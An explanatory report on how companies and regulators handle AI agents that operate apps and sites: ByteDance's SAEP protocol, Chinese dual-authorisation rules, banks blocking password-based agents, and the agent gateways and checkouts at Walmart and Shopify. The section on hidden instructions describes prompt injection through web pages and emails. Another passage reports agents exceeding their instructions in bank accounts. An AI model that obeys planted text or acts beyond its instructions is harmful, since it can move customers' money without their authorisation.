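ByteDance released a consumer version of the assistant on 14 September 2026, and ZTE's Nubia NaviX Ultra went on sale with it two days later, priced from 5,999 yuan. Operating apps through the screen was now only a beta feature. ByteDance also introduced the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which lets developers declare what the assistant may do in their apps. They can ban it from the whole app or only from certain actions, such as taking screenshots, deleting content or collecting rewards. Developers can also set these limits by emailing ByteDance, according to Securities Times's *豆包AI助手推出SAEP协议*.

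ByteDance gave developers 30 days' notice, and what the assistant may do depends on their answer:

| App | During the notice period | After 14 October |
|---|---|---|
| The phone's own apps and ByteDance's | Operates | Operates |
| An app that agreed | Operates | Operates |
| An app that refused | Does not operate | Does not operate |
| An app that did not answer | Does not operate | Opens gradually, lower-risk apps first |

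Yan (2026) reports in *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车* that after 14 September owners of the first phone could no longer use the assistant to order taxis or takeaway food, and that some complained they were no longer used to ordering by hand.

SAEP does for apps roughly what robots.txt does for websites, and it likewise assumes permission unless the developer refuses. Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, welcomed the notice period but doubted that it would reach small developers. He also asked who would compensate for any losses before a developer noticed the agent and refused it. Sui Gang, a security researcher, pointed out that under the protocol's own terms, the phone's ability to fully enforce limits on particular actions depends on the software version. *授权分野、制度围栏，AI手机走到十字路口* (Yang Zishan, 2026) reports Zhang's and Sui's comments.

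Asking for consent first could also limit agents mainly to the largest apps. Apple's App Intents and Google's AppFunctions let an agent use only the functions that a developer has chosen to offer. This respects the developer's wishes, but offering functions takes work, and developers of small apps may never do it. According to Yang Zishan, Google's Play store rules have also prohibited the alternative since January 2026, in which AI tools read the screen and press buttons for the user.

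Yang Liang (2026) reported in *155款APP拒绝豆包助手AI自动化操作，腾讯、阿里、美团、快手在列* that 155 apps had refused by the end of the notice period, including many from Tencent, Alibaba, Meituan and the video company Kuaishou. These are a small share of all Chinese apps, but people use some of them every day. In September, the ride-hailing company Caocao was one of the few outside firms that had joined. Caocao earns money from completed rides, but Meituan, which refused, also earns commission on orders, so a company's source of income alone doesn't determine whether it joins.

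### Chinese rules on agents that use the screen

The main question for Chinese regulators and courts has been whether an agent needs the app's permission as well as the user's. An industry committee published guidelines in favour of this "dual authorisation" on the day the first Doubao phone came out, so they were not a response to the dispute. Under the guidelines, agents must not imitate a user to get past an app's checks, but the committee concedes that a reliable way to give both permissions will take time to develop.

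On 30 April 2026, the Guangzhou Internet Court heard China's first unfair-competition case about an AI agent and ordered an interim ban on the disputed conduct. Yang Zishan reads the order as judicial recognition of dual authorisation, though it is not a final ruling. Three months later, American appeal judges in Amazon's case against Perplexity ruled the other way, but they were interpreting a law about computer intrusion. An agent could comply with that law and still compete unfairly.

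Financial apps now have the strictest rules. An industry standard prohibits agents from operating a financial app's screen without the institution's permission, and in August the Payment & Clearing Association of China introduced a "know your agent" pact. Officials have also begun work on a mandatory national standard.

Many legal scholars oppose dual authorisation outside such sensitive areas. Ge Jiangqiu of Fudan University argues that an agent only assists the user or acts for them, so the legal effects of its actions belong to the user. Zhai Wei, a competition lawyer at East China University of Political Science and Law, adds that Chinese law lets people move their own data between services, and that a dominant platform may break antitrust law if it refuses agents without good reason. Most speakers at the Fudan seminar accepted an extra check for payments but not for everyday errands.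 The case against dual authorisation is strongest for tasks such as price comparison, where a mistake does little harm. It is weaker for WeChat, where the screen also shows messages from people who never agreed to let an agent read them.

On 6 November 2026 China's industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent installed. It calls for app developers to declare whether they allow agents to operate their apps, according to Zhou's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). Manufacturers must have the agent tested before a device can get a network licence. Agents on these devices should also carry a unique identity code, according to National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). If apps can read that code, they will no longer have to guess whether an agent is operating them, and they could use it to admit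 a partner's agent and block a competitor's.

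## Refusals by banks, Delta Air Lines and Yelp

In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase and the brokerage Charles Schwab confirmed that they were keeping AI agents out of customers' accounts, and agents were failing to book flights with Delta Air Lines. Banks and airlines sell little advertising on their own websites, so these cases help test whether lost advertising explains why sites block agents. Yelp, by contrast, publishes reviews of local businesses and earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. It also refuses agents, but makes an exception for those that pay.

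### What each company refuses

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors on 13 October that letting in "just any outside agent" was too risky. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports a spokesperson saying that the bank stops agents when it detects them using customers' login details, but supports data sharing that customers have authorised. This sharing goes through intermediaries such as Plaid, which supplies account data to Meta's Muse. In principle, Muse could therefore tell a JPMorgan customer their balance but couldn't log in and pay a bill.

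Schwab blocks every unauthorised agent that tries to log in, whether or not it is there to move money. *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Rick Wurster, as saying that a particular agent might try "30, 40, 50 times" a week. Some clients already trade through AI models, using connections that Schwab controls. *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a pilot in which traders can connect one AI model, while Schwab handles the login. An approved model can help clients buy shares but can't transfer their cash.

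Citigroup and Bank of America announced similar limits in the same week as JPMorgan and Schwab. All four still let authorised services read balances, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

Delta's position is less clear. The Verge report quoted by Slashdot says that Delta is preventing agents from booking tickets. But according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Delta told TechCrunch only that it has no integration for bookings by outside agents, and did not confirm deliberately blocking any. A browser agent doesn't need an integration, so the lack of one can't explain a failed booking, though ordinary bot detection might. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, notes that sites can mistake agents for scrapers, and Muse has run into bot checks even at Walmart, one of Meta's partners.

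| Company | An agent that uses the site as a customer would | Approved alternative |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks it from accounts | Read-only data through services such as Plaid |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks it from accounts | Connections that can trade but not move money |
| Delta | Bookings fail, but Delta has not confirmed a deliberate block | None |
| Yelp | Refuses it | A paid data licence |

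### Passwords

A bank has a stronger security case than a shop, because a customer can return the wrong shoes but may never recover a mistaken transfer. The two ways of connecting an agent to a bank account also carry very different risks. A connection through Plaid typically works like this:

1. The customer picks their bank in the agent's app, and Plaid sends them to the bank's own login page.
2. The bank checks who they are and asks which accounts they want to share.
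3. The bank gives Plaid a token, a coded pass that works only for those accounts and that the customer can cancel.
4. Plaid uses the token to collect balances and transactions, and passes them to the agent.

The agent never receives the password. If the customer hands over the password instead, the agent can do anything the customer can, and the bank can't easily limit one without limiting the other. Wurster told Bloomberg TV that neither the client nor Schwab can fully control what an outside system does with a password, InternetUA reports. A company that stores many people's bank passwords is also an attractive target for thieves.

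Axios reported on 22 October that large US banks had found agents using customers' passwords to operate in accounts. According to the report, some agents seemed to have exceeded their instructions, and some had contacted the banks' call centres. But Axios relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Morgan Stanley, which had begun restricting agents, said it had seen no rogue ones on its systems.

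### Hidden instructions

An agent can also go wrong even if nobody has stolen a password, because it may obey instructions planted in a web page or an email. A bank can't prevent this by keeping such instructions off its own pages, because the agent may read them on a shopping site and then act on them in the customer's account.

AI companies have reduced this risk but not eliminated it. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that planted instructions still succeeded about 1% of the time in tests of its best-protected browser agent. If 100,000 agents with access to bank accounts each faced one such attack, it would succeed against about 1,000 of them. A bank has to plan for the most determined attackers, even though most planted text is probably cruder than the attacks in Anthropic's tests and newer agents may resist better.

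Other incidents are weaker support for blocking customers' agents. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance note on a crime campaign in which three AI agents allegedly breached at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them. Those agents worked for criminals, so refusing Muse would not have stopped them, although the same bot detection might catch both criminals' and customers' agents.

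### Who pays for a mistake

JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, warned that customers who give an agent their login details could be liable for what the agent does. US rules normally limit a customer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the customer reports it promptly. That protection generally doesn't cover transfers made by someone the customer gave their login details to, unless the customer has already told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions.

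Suppose an agent should pay a $120 electricity bill but sends $1,200. The customer chose the agent and gave it access, so the bank can reasonably argue that it isn't responsible for the loss. If planted text makes the agent send $1,200 to a thief, it is harder to say who is responsible. The customer authorised the agent but not the theft, the bank received a correct password, and the agent's maker may have promised nothing. Even if the bank wins that argument, it still has an angry customer and may decide that a refund is cheaper than losing them.

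PYMNTS reports that Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers. This suggests that the bank thinks contracts can partly solve the problem. If an agent's maker agreed to cover losses up to a certain amount, a bank would have less reason to ban all transfers below that amount.

Security and liability explain the ban on password logins well, especially since the banks offer a safer way to read the same data. They explain the ban on moving money through approved connections less well, because a bank could instead set a low limit or ask the customer to confirm each payment. Other financial companies have different rules. Robinhood lets connected agents trade and make credit card purchases without the customer approving each one, according to Cohen. Scalable Capital in Germany requires approval for every trade and, like Schwab, doesn't let AI models withdraw money.

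### What banks earn from idle money

Banks also have a commercial reason to stop agents from moving money. Many people leave cash in accounts that pay no interest, and the bank keeps what it earns by lending or investing that cash. An agent could look for a better rate every day and move the money. Citigroup and Bank of America worry about losing deposits this way, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Huxiu's *银行封杀AI Agent，不是怕被盗，是怕1.6万亿存款被AI搬家* (2026).

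JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. If they had to pay 1.5% on all of it:

$1.6 trillion × 1.5% = $24 billion a year

This is a worst case, because much of the money belongs to businesses that need it for wages and bills, and many people would not let software empty their current account. If agents persuaded the banks' customers to move 5% of the total, replacing it at the same rate would still cost $1.2 billion a year. None of that money comes from advertising. Agents threaten the income that news sites earn from people's attention, but they also threaten the part of banks' income that depends on customers not paying attention.

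The ban on moving money protects customers from theft and the bank from losing deposits, so it is unclear from the ban alone which motive matters more. Suppose a customer wants an agent to transfer cash only to their own savings account at another bank, an account both banks have already verified. A thief would gain little from this transfer, but the first bank would lose the deposit. If the first bank still refused the transfer after other security checks, concern about deposits would be the better explanation.

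JPMorgan is building its own cash tool, Smart Cash, and Schwab has introduced an assistant called Charley. PYMNTS describes Smart Cash as a "sweep", a service that usually moves spare cash to where it earns more. If JPMorgan's customers want software to do this, the bank would clearly rather supply it. Smaller banks, meanwhile, are giving outside agents access to accounts, as Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*. They face many of the same security risks, but they have fewer idle deposits to lose and may win customers from JPMorgan.

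Very little money is at stake so far. If 50 different Schwab clients a week tried to use an agent, and each had $100,000 in cash, their cash would total $260 million after a year, or about 0.002% of the $13.33 trillion that clients hold at Schwab. Wurster takes the low number of attempts as a sign that few clients want to hand over their passwords. Investors were more worried about the future, and Schwab's shares fell more than 6% in one session over fears about Muse. Schwab may be acting early because it is easier to refuse a few dozen logins than to withdraw a service that a million clients use.

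### Seats, bags and fare searches

Delta has a different kind of income to protect, from the seat upgrades, checked bags and insurance that airlines sell while a passenger is booking. An agent looking for the cheapest flight may skip all these offers.

Suppose an airline makes $10 on a basic fare. One in five people who see an offer of extra legroom pays $60 for it, and the seat costs the airline almost nothing to provide:

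$60 ÷ 5 = $12 per booking

The airline makes an average profit of $22 when people book but $10 when agents book and ignore the offer, which is less than half as much. These figures are illustrative, but Tunguz (2026), in *No Shirt, No Shoes, No Service for Bots*, puts advertising and add-ons at 12% to 20% of revenue and 100% to 127% of operating profit at companies such as United Airlines and Amazon, and says that both block agents at checkout. A share of profit above 100% means either that the company loses money on everything else it sells or that the calculation leaves out some of the add-ons' costs. A company wouldn't lose all its profit as soon as agents arrived, because agents make only some of the bookings and can buy extras too.

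Lost advertising explains little about Delta's refusal, but the loss of customers' attention may explain more, because an offer of extra legroom, like an advertisement, works only if someone sees it. Lost add-on sales are also easier to recover than lost advertising. An agent told that its user is tall might choose extra legroom without being asked, and an airline that built an integration could include the price of every extra in the data it sends. Add-on sales therefore give Delta a reason to control how agents book, but not necessarily to block them permanently.

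Server load is another possible reason. A June 2026 Techdirt article that otherwise defended automated access acknowledged that AI bots can slow a website or take it offline. A person might check four flights before booking, while an agent that compares three airports over seven days, with two departure times each, runs 42 searches and may repeat them the next day in case the price has dropped. The extra load could matter to an airline, but it can't explain Schwab's refusal of a few dozen logins a week.

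Airlines also resisted intermediaries long before AI agents existed. In 2021, Southwest Airlines won a court order that stopped the travel site Kiwi from selling its tickets without permission. An airline that sells directly can contact passengers about delays, offer them upgrades later and sign them up for its loyalty programme. If an agent handles all of this, passengers may see the airline only as one price in a list. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, thinks this is why many established businesses refuse agents, and adds that blocking costs little and gives them more time. Meta replies that a company that turns away an agent also turns away the customer using it.

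Delta should worry more than JPMorgan about losing customers by refusing agents, since few people will move their salary, mortgage and savings to another bank because Muse can't log in to Chase. Even companies in the same business disagree about whether refusing agents is worthwhile. Huxiu reports that the travel site Booking refuses them while its rival Expedia works with them.

### Yelp's paid licence

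Yelp told TechCrunch that it admits only AI agents that pay for its data licensing programme. A plausible reason is that other agents would reduce its advertising revenue. Restaurants and plumbers pay Yelp to appear above other results, and Yelp earns nothing from them if an agent reads the reviews and recommends a single business to its user.

Licence fees can replace that income. Suppose a person's visit earns Yelp 5 cents in advertising on average. If each agent request replaces one visit, a licence that works out at 5 cents a request leaves Yelp no worse off. If only half the requests replace a visit, 2.5 cents is enough. Payment per crawl works in much the same way for publishers.

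But Yelp would have a reason to charge even if it sold no advertising, because its reviews took years to collect and AI companies can build products on them. The licence is consistent with both explanations. It does show that Yelp objects to free use, since agents see no more advertisements after their makers have paid. Neely calls the policy "a price list, not a principle". JPMorgan and Schwab, by contrast, have not offered to let an agent use a customer's password for a fee.

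### The right to share bank data

Bank customers in the United States may have a legal argument that Delta's and Yelp's customers lack. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, requires financial companies to give consumers their own account information in electronic form on request. The Act defines a consumer to include an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for a person. Congress meant a legal agent, such as someone with power of attorney, and whether a company like Plaid or Meta qualifies is disputed.

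The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the law, interpreted it broadly in an October 2024 rule that required banks to share data with a third party that the customer had authorised. The largest banks were to comply first, from April 2026. A Kentucky bank and two banking associations sued on the day the bureau issued the rule, arguing that Congress had not given it the power to require this. Under new leadership, the bureau agreed with much of their case and then decided to rewrite the rule. On 29 October 2025, a federal judge in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the 2024 version until it finished the rewrite, though the statute itself remains in force.

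Even the 2024 rule would not have forced JPMorgan to let Muse operate an account. It gave customers a right to access their balances, transactions, upcoming bills and the account details that another service needs to set up a payment. A customer could share their account number with a payment company, but the rule did not require the bank to accept an agent's instruction to send money. JPMorgan's present policy of sharing data while refusing agents' logins is broadly compatible with the rule.

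A right to act is possible in principle. European Union law has separate rules for companies that read account data and companies that start payments, and banks must deal with both if the customer agrees. A regulator must authorise the companies, and the law specifies who must refund an unauthorised payment. This refund rule addresses Barnum's concern about liability more directly than a right to data does.

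The other American dispute is about who pays for the data. The 2024 rule banned fees for sharing it. In July 2025, JPMorgan told data companies that it planned to charge them, and by November it had agreements with the companies, including Plaid, that made more than 95% of the requests it received. The bank argues that other companies profit from the secure systems it pays for. Financial technology companies reply that the data belongs to the customer, and that a high enough fee would let a bank shut out its competitors without openly refusing them.

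Agents could make the fees matter more because they may check accounts far more often than older services do. At an illustrative tenth of a cent per request, the maker of a budgeting app that checks an account once a day would pay 3 cents a month. An agent that checks every hour makes about 720 requests a month, which would cost 72 cents. A paid service could afford that, but the maker of a free agent with 10 million users would owe $7.2 million a month for account checks alone.

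## Retailers that let agents in, and the terms they set

JPMorgan lets approved services read a customer's balance but not move money. Walmart has gone further, announcing in October 2026 that customers' AI agents would soon be able to buy from it on their own, up to a spending limit. A month earlier Shopify, whose software runs online shops for other businesses, had opened those shops' checkouts to Meta's agent Muse, which Amazon had just blocked. Walmart and Shopify earn money when somebody buys, so they have less to fear from agents than a news site does. Walmart still wants to control how agents shop, partly because its first attempt at selling through an AI company went badly.

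### The checkout inside ChatGPT

In October 2025, Walmart (2025) announced that people would soon be able to buy its products through Instant Checkout, a feature OpenAI had added to ChatGPT. Shopify and Etsy supported it too. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026) describes how a purchase worked:

1. Someone told ChatGPT what they were looking for.
2. ChatGPT recommended products from across the web.
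3. If the seller had enabled Instant Checkout, the buyer confirmed the shipping details and paid the seller without leaving ChatGPT.
4. The seller delivered the product and dealt with any returns or questions.

Instant Checkout was part of a larger project, the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), that OpenAI developed with the payment company Stripe. A commerce protocol is a shared format for messages between an agent and a shop, so the agent doesn't have to read the shop's pages or click its buttons. ACP was meant to separate finding a product from paying for it, according to The Keyword, but Instant Checkout kept both inside ChatGPT.

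Walmart offered about 200,000 products for sale inside ChatGPT from November 2025, Search Engine Land reported. In March 2026 Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive who oversees design and product, told WIRED that these products sold less well than those that required a click through to Walmart's website. The share of shoppers who bought was one third as high inside ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Walmart's ChatGPT checkout flopped*.

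The checkout may not explain the whole gap. The two groups of products may have differed, and people who click through to a shop are probably keener to buy. A higher conversion rate also doesn't necessarily mean more sales. If 1,000 people see a product in ChatGPT and 1% buy it there, Walmart gets 10 orders. If they must click through first, and 3% of those who click then buy, Walmart needs a third of the 1,000 to click to get the same 10 orders. Still, Walmart knew its total sales when it chose to replace the feature.

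OpenAI gave it up at about the same time. According to MediaPost, the company wrote that the first version lacked flexibility and that merchants would use their own checkouts "while we focus our efforts on product discovery". Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* points out that when the sale happens on the merchant's site, ChatGPT only refers customers, as search engines always have.

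### Walmart's assistant inside other companies' assistants

Walmart replaced OpenAI's checkout in ChatGPT with its own shopping assistant, Sparky, starting with paying subscribers in March 2026. Customers log in to their Walmart accounts, keep one shopping cart across ChatGPT and Walmart, and pay in Walmart's system, according to The Paypers' *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms*. Walmart planned the same for Google's Gemini and was talking to Anthropic about Claude. The cosmetics chain Sephora has a similar ChatGPT app, which includes its loyalty programme and personal recommendations. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reported that Sephora would add checkout later.

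Walmart and Google announced their partnership on 11 January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Teams With Google to Promote 'Agent-Led Commerce'*. It uses the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google developed with Walmart, Shopify, Etsy, Target and other retailers. UCP lets an agent deal directly with a retailer's systems. According to RetailWire, the retailer can also put its own loyalty reminders and offers into the conversation and keep control of the customer relationship. Retailers can therefore do some of the selling in the conversation that they used to do on a web page. For example, someone who asks Gemini for running shoes might also get a Walmart offer on socks.

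Danker says that agents from Google and OpenAI ultimately work with Sparky. Constellation Research's *Walmart's agentic commerce vision* suggests that Walmart may be co-opting the AI companies. That reading is generous to Walmart, because ChatGPT or Gemini still receives the customer's request first and could suggest another shop.

### How an agent will buy from Walmart

Walmart's assistant, Sparky, suits people who take part in the conversation. For agents that shop on their own, Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) introduced a direct connection called the Walmart Agent Gateway, a separate profile for each agent, and a set of terms. Agents already shop on Walmart's website through a browser, but Walmart says this is slow and the agents often make errors or get stuck. They also log in as the customer, so the order history doesn't show whether the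 customer or the agent chose an item.

Rijo (2026), in *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits*, sets out the new arrangement, which Walmart planned to launch within a month. A purchase should go roughly like this:

1. The customer asks an agent to buy something from Walmart. The first time the agent uses the gateway, Walmart creates a profile for it.
2. The customer signs in to Walmart and links the profile to their account.
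3. The customer decides whether to approve every purchase or let the agent spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200.
4. The agent picks from the products that Walmart makes available to it.
5. The agent places the order, after asking for approval if the customer requires it. It never sees the card number.
6. The order appears in the customer's account, apart from the customer's own purchases.

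Walmart compares giving an agent a spending limit to adding a cardholder to a credit card. The account holder pays for whatever the extra cardholder buys, so the comparison suggests that customers will pay for an agent's mistakes, at least within the limit. Walmart has not said whether the limit applies to each order, each day or each month. If it applies to each order, an agent with a $100 limit could spend $1,000 in ten orders.

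Customers can delete a profile at any time, and Walmart will block agents that break its terms. For now, companies that build agents need an invitation to use the gateway. The profiles address much of what Amazon says it dislikes about Muse, because the agent has to identify itself and the customer logs in with the retailer. Retailers worried about undeclared agents and shared passwords therefore have an alternative to refusing agents.

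*Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (Albu, 2026) reports that Muse users can pay at Shopify stores through Shop Pay, Shopify's payment service. A small shoe shop on Shopify can therefore take an order from Muse without building its own gateway.

The four arrangements divide the sale differently:

| Arrangement | Who selects the products | Where the customer pays | What the AI company can learn |
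|---|---|---|---|
| Instant Checkout in ChatGPT | ChatGPT | In ChatGPT | The request and the order |
| Sparky in ChatGPT | Sparky, once the customer reaches it | In Walmart's system | What the customer types in ChatGPT |
| Muse with Shop Pay | Muse | Through Shop Pay | The request and the order |
| Walmart Agent Gateway | Walmart makes the list and the agent picks from it | Through the customer's Walmart account | The request and the order, but not the card number |

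In all four cases, the AI company can learn what the customer asked for even if the customer buys elsewhere, while Walmart sees only the part of the search that reaches it.

### Who makes the list

An agent that uses an agreed interface with Walmart can choose only from the products Walmart sends it, whereas an agent that browses the website can open any product page. Manic (2026), in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*, points out that Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how it ranks them.

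This matters for advertising because Walmart, like Amazon, sells sponsored listings. If Walmart sends an agent 10 pairs of running shoes out of 500, a seller whose shoes are left out has no chance of a sale, however good the price, whereas a shopper on a web page could scroll down and find them. A place on the short list could therefore be worth more to a seller than a high position on a page, and Walmart could charge for it even though no person sees the list.

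The design leaves Walmart free to sell places on the list it gives Muse, though there is no public evidence that it does. If it did, it would have to decide whether to label the paid places for the agent. In the 2025 tests, GPT-4.1 mostly avoided products marked as sponsored when it received them as data, so labels could make the places worthless. Without labels, the customer's agent would be choosing from advertisements with no indication that they were paid for.

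A retailer with an advertising business can admit agents without giving up all its advertising, as long as it controls what they see. Amazon could also build a gateway that does this, but it has more to lose than Walmart if sellers won't pay for places on an agent's list, because advertising makes up a much larger share of its revenue. EMARKETER calls Amazon "understandably reluctant" to hurt that business.

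### Why a shop can gain where a marketplace loses

The marketplace in the earlier example earned $10 in advertising clicks and $6 in commission for each $40 pair of shoes it sold to people, but only the $6 when agents did the shopping. The same sale looks very different to the shop that makes the shoes. Say the shop earns $20 on each pair before it pays for marketing, and that it paid for all ten of those clicks:

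| Route to the sale | Paid for clicks | Paid in commission | Shop keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person buys on the marketplace | $10 | $6 | $4 |
| An agent buys on the marketplace without a billable click | $0 | $6 | $14 |
| An agent buys from the shop's own website | $0 | $0 | $20 |

In the second row, the shop saves the $10 that the marketplace loses. In the third row, it also saves the commission, which helps explain why businesses that sell through their own websites might welcome Muse. Shopify sells these businesses software and payment services, so it benefits when they take more orders, whether or not anyone looks at an advertisement.

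Several things can reduce a shop's gain from letting agents in. The agent's maker may charge the shop for each order. A person shopping for shoes may also buy socks, while an agent buys what is on its list. The shop might also have received some of the orders anyway.

Shoppers who reach Walmart through AI agents are more inclined to buy, and many have already made up their minds when they arrive, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Sees Higher Conversion Rates From AI Shoppers* (2026). But many of them may be regular Walmart customers using a new route. To know whether agents increase its sales, Walmart would have to find out how many of these shoppers would otherwise have gone to Amazon or Target.

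It is also unclear how many people will let an agent pay. Muse has had more than 10 million downloads in the United States and Canada, according to Sensor Tower figures in The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026), but downloads don't measure how many people use it to buy things. Sataua (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* that most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money. But in an earlier YouGov poll cited by EMARKETER, 42% of US adults said they were somewhat or very likely to let an agent buy for them if it could guarantee the best possible price. Retailers may dislike that condition, since an agent that always finds the lowest price will push their margins down.

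### Depending on the agent's ranking

In *Walmart's deal with ChatGPT should worry every ecommerce small business*, Mohamood (2025) asks what happens when customers stop coming to a shop's website entirely. Mohamood runs alby, a company that sells AI shopping tools to retailers, and so has a commercial interest in the question, but the worry is reasonable. A shop that welcomes agents because they bring extra orders may later be unable to do without them.

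Take a shop with 100 direct orders a month and a $20 margin on each, or $2,000 in all. It joins an agent's shopping service, which brings 40 new orders. Half of its existing customers also start using the agent, so the shop now gets 50 orders directly and 90 through the agent. What it earns depends on the fee:

| The shop's situation | From direct orders | From the agent's orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
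| Before joining | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Agent's maker charges $2 an order | $1,000 | $1,620 | $2,620 |
| Agent's maker charges $10 an order | $1,000 | $900 | $1,900 |
| Shop leaves, and the agent's users buy elsewhere | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

At $10 an order, the shop earns less than it did before it joined, but it will keep paying because leaving would cost it another $900. Many sellers are in much the same position with Amazon today.

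Competition between agents would keep the fee down. If the shop's 90 orders came from Muse, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in similar numbers, it could drop the agent with the highest fee and lose only about a quarter of those orders. New agents are still appearing. On the day Walmart announced its gateway, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet, which can make purchases with its user's approval. Walmart can use this competition to negotiate better terms because an agent that can't buy from Walmart is clearly less useful. A small shoe shop has less bargaining power, since nobody would give up Muse because it can't buy there.

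An agent's maker can also harm sellers without charging a fee. If it changes how its agent compares shoes, a shop that was on every shortlist may disappear from them, and the owner may never learn why. An independent seller that reaches agents through Walmart's gateway has to get past two hidden rankings, first Walmart's and then the agent's.

### Advertisements for people who use agents, and for the agents

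OpenAI has retreated to "product discovery", the part of shopping where search engines and marketplaces earn their advertising money. It had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT before then. A shop that makes a $20 profit on a pair of shoes, and sells a pair to one in ten people who click its advertisement, can pay Amazon or OpenAI up to $2 a click without losing money.

Sellers could also aim advertisements at the agents themselves. Months before its ChatGPT deal, Walmart (2025) predicted that retailers would need "advertising strategies tailored for agents" and a version of search engine optimisation for them. It reasoned that agents may be less influenced by emotive images. Walmart expected such advertising to supplement existing advertising, much as social media advertising did.

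*Time* sells text advertisements in pages it makes for AI systems. In a shop, though, a seller can cut its price instead of advertising to agents. The shoe shop spent $10 on clicks for each pair it sold to people on the marketplace. If it took $10 off the price instead, it would still keep $4 a pair, or slightly more if the commission falls with the price, and any agent that compares prices would detect the cut. Sellers whose offers are no better than their rivals' would have more reason to pay for persuasive wording, which swayed several models in experiments.

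News sites have no price to cut. *Towards an Agent-First Web* sketches a way for their advertisements to travel with the answer:

1. The publisher attaches a machine-readable advertisement to its article.
2. The agent reads the article and passes the advertisement along with its answer.
3. The assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, shows the advertisement to the user at a suitable point.
4. The advertisement counts as an impression when it reaches the person, and the money goes to the publisher.

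The idea sensibly puts the advertisement where a person is still looking, but the low revenue is a problem. The news site in the earlier example earned 6 cents per visitor by showing 12 advertisements at $5 per thousand. An answer with room for one advertisement at that price would earn half a cent. To make up for a lost visit, the advertisement would have to sell for $60 per thousand. An advertisement for running shoes beside a question about running shoes might fetch that, but one beside a summary of the day's news probably wouldn't. If the answer draws on five articles, five publishers also have a claim to the revenue, and the paper notes that the web has no way to measure how much each source contributed.

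The paper also admits that AI companies have little incentive to show these advertisements. OpenAI, for example, would have to give away a space in ChatGPT that it could sell. A large shop has some power to insist on its terms because the agent needs it to accept the order, but a publisher has much less because the agent needs nothing more from the publisher once it has read the article.

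## Proposals for who should decide whether an agent may enter

Walmart chooses which agents may use its gateway, and Amazon has chosen to keep Muse out of its store. People disagree about whether companies should have that power. Some would let a site's owner refuse any agent, some would let users send whichever agent they like, and others would let owners refuse agents only for certain reasons.

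One example can test all three positions. A shopper logs in to a marketplace that sells sponsored listings and asks an agent to compare prices for running shoes. A person might open 5 pages and click one sponsored listing, which earns the marketplace $1. The agent opens 100 pages, makes no billable clicks, and reports the three best offers. It can see the shopper's address and past orders but is not allowed to buy anything, so the marketplace earns no commission either.

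### The owner's right to refuse

The marketplace owns its servers, and US courts have sometimes protected servers as property. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court stopped a company from collecting auction listings with a crawler that generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. The court treated this as trespass to chattels, meaning interference with someone's movable property. But in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court rejected Intel's claim against a man who had sent mass emails to its employees, because the emails hadn't damaged or impaired Intel's computers. One shopper's agent does no more damage to a marketplace's servers than those emails did to Intel's, but a million agents might do more.

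The marketplace can also rely on its contract with the shopper, who accepted its terms when opening the account. Logging in matters because a court in *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024) allowed a company to collect public data without logging in. The argument is weaker on fairness, since few shoppers read the terms and none can negotiate them.

The cost of serving agents is another argument for refusing them. Platforms cited in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* report that an agent may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person, the same ratio as in the example. If each page costs 0.02 cents to serve (an illustrative figure), the agent's visit costs the marketplace 2 cents and the person's costs 0.1 cents. The marketplace also loses the $1 click, 50 times the cost of serving the agent. The lost income is therefore a much better reason to refuse the agent than the load on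 the servers. That income pays for the search engine, the reviews and the fraud checks that make the prices worth comparing.

American competition law mostly supports the owner. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court affirmed that companies generally have no duty to help their competitors. But if owners need no reason to refuse an agent, they can refuse it for bad reasons. The marketplace could block the agent for finding lower prices elsewhere, and the shopper would lose the comparison when it would save the most money.

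### The user's right to choose

Opponents argue that the shopper is already entitled to see these pages, and the agent is only a way of looking at them. People choose their own browsers, many use ad blockers, and blind people use screen readers. Techdirt's *We’re Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* warns that if sites could block every such tool that hadn't paid, accessibility tools might suffer too. The article's writer uses an AI editor to check drafts against their sources, but it won't read stories from *The New York Times* and NBC News. The writer wants only to check a few articles, not to train a model on them.

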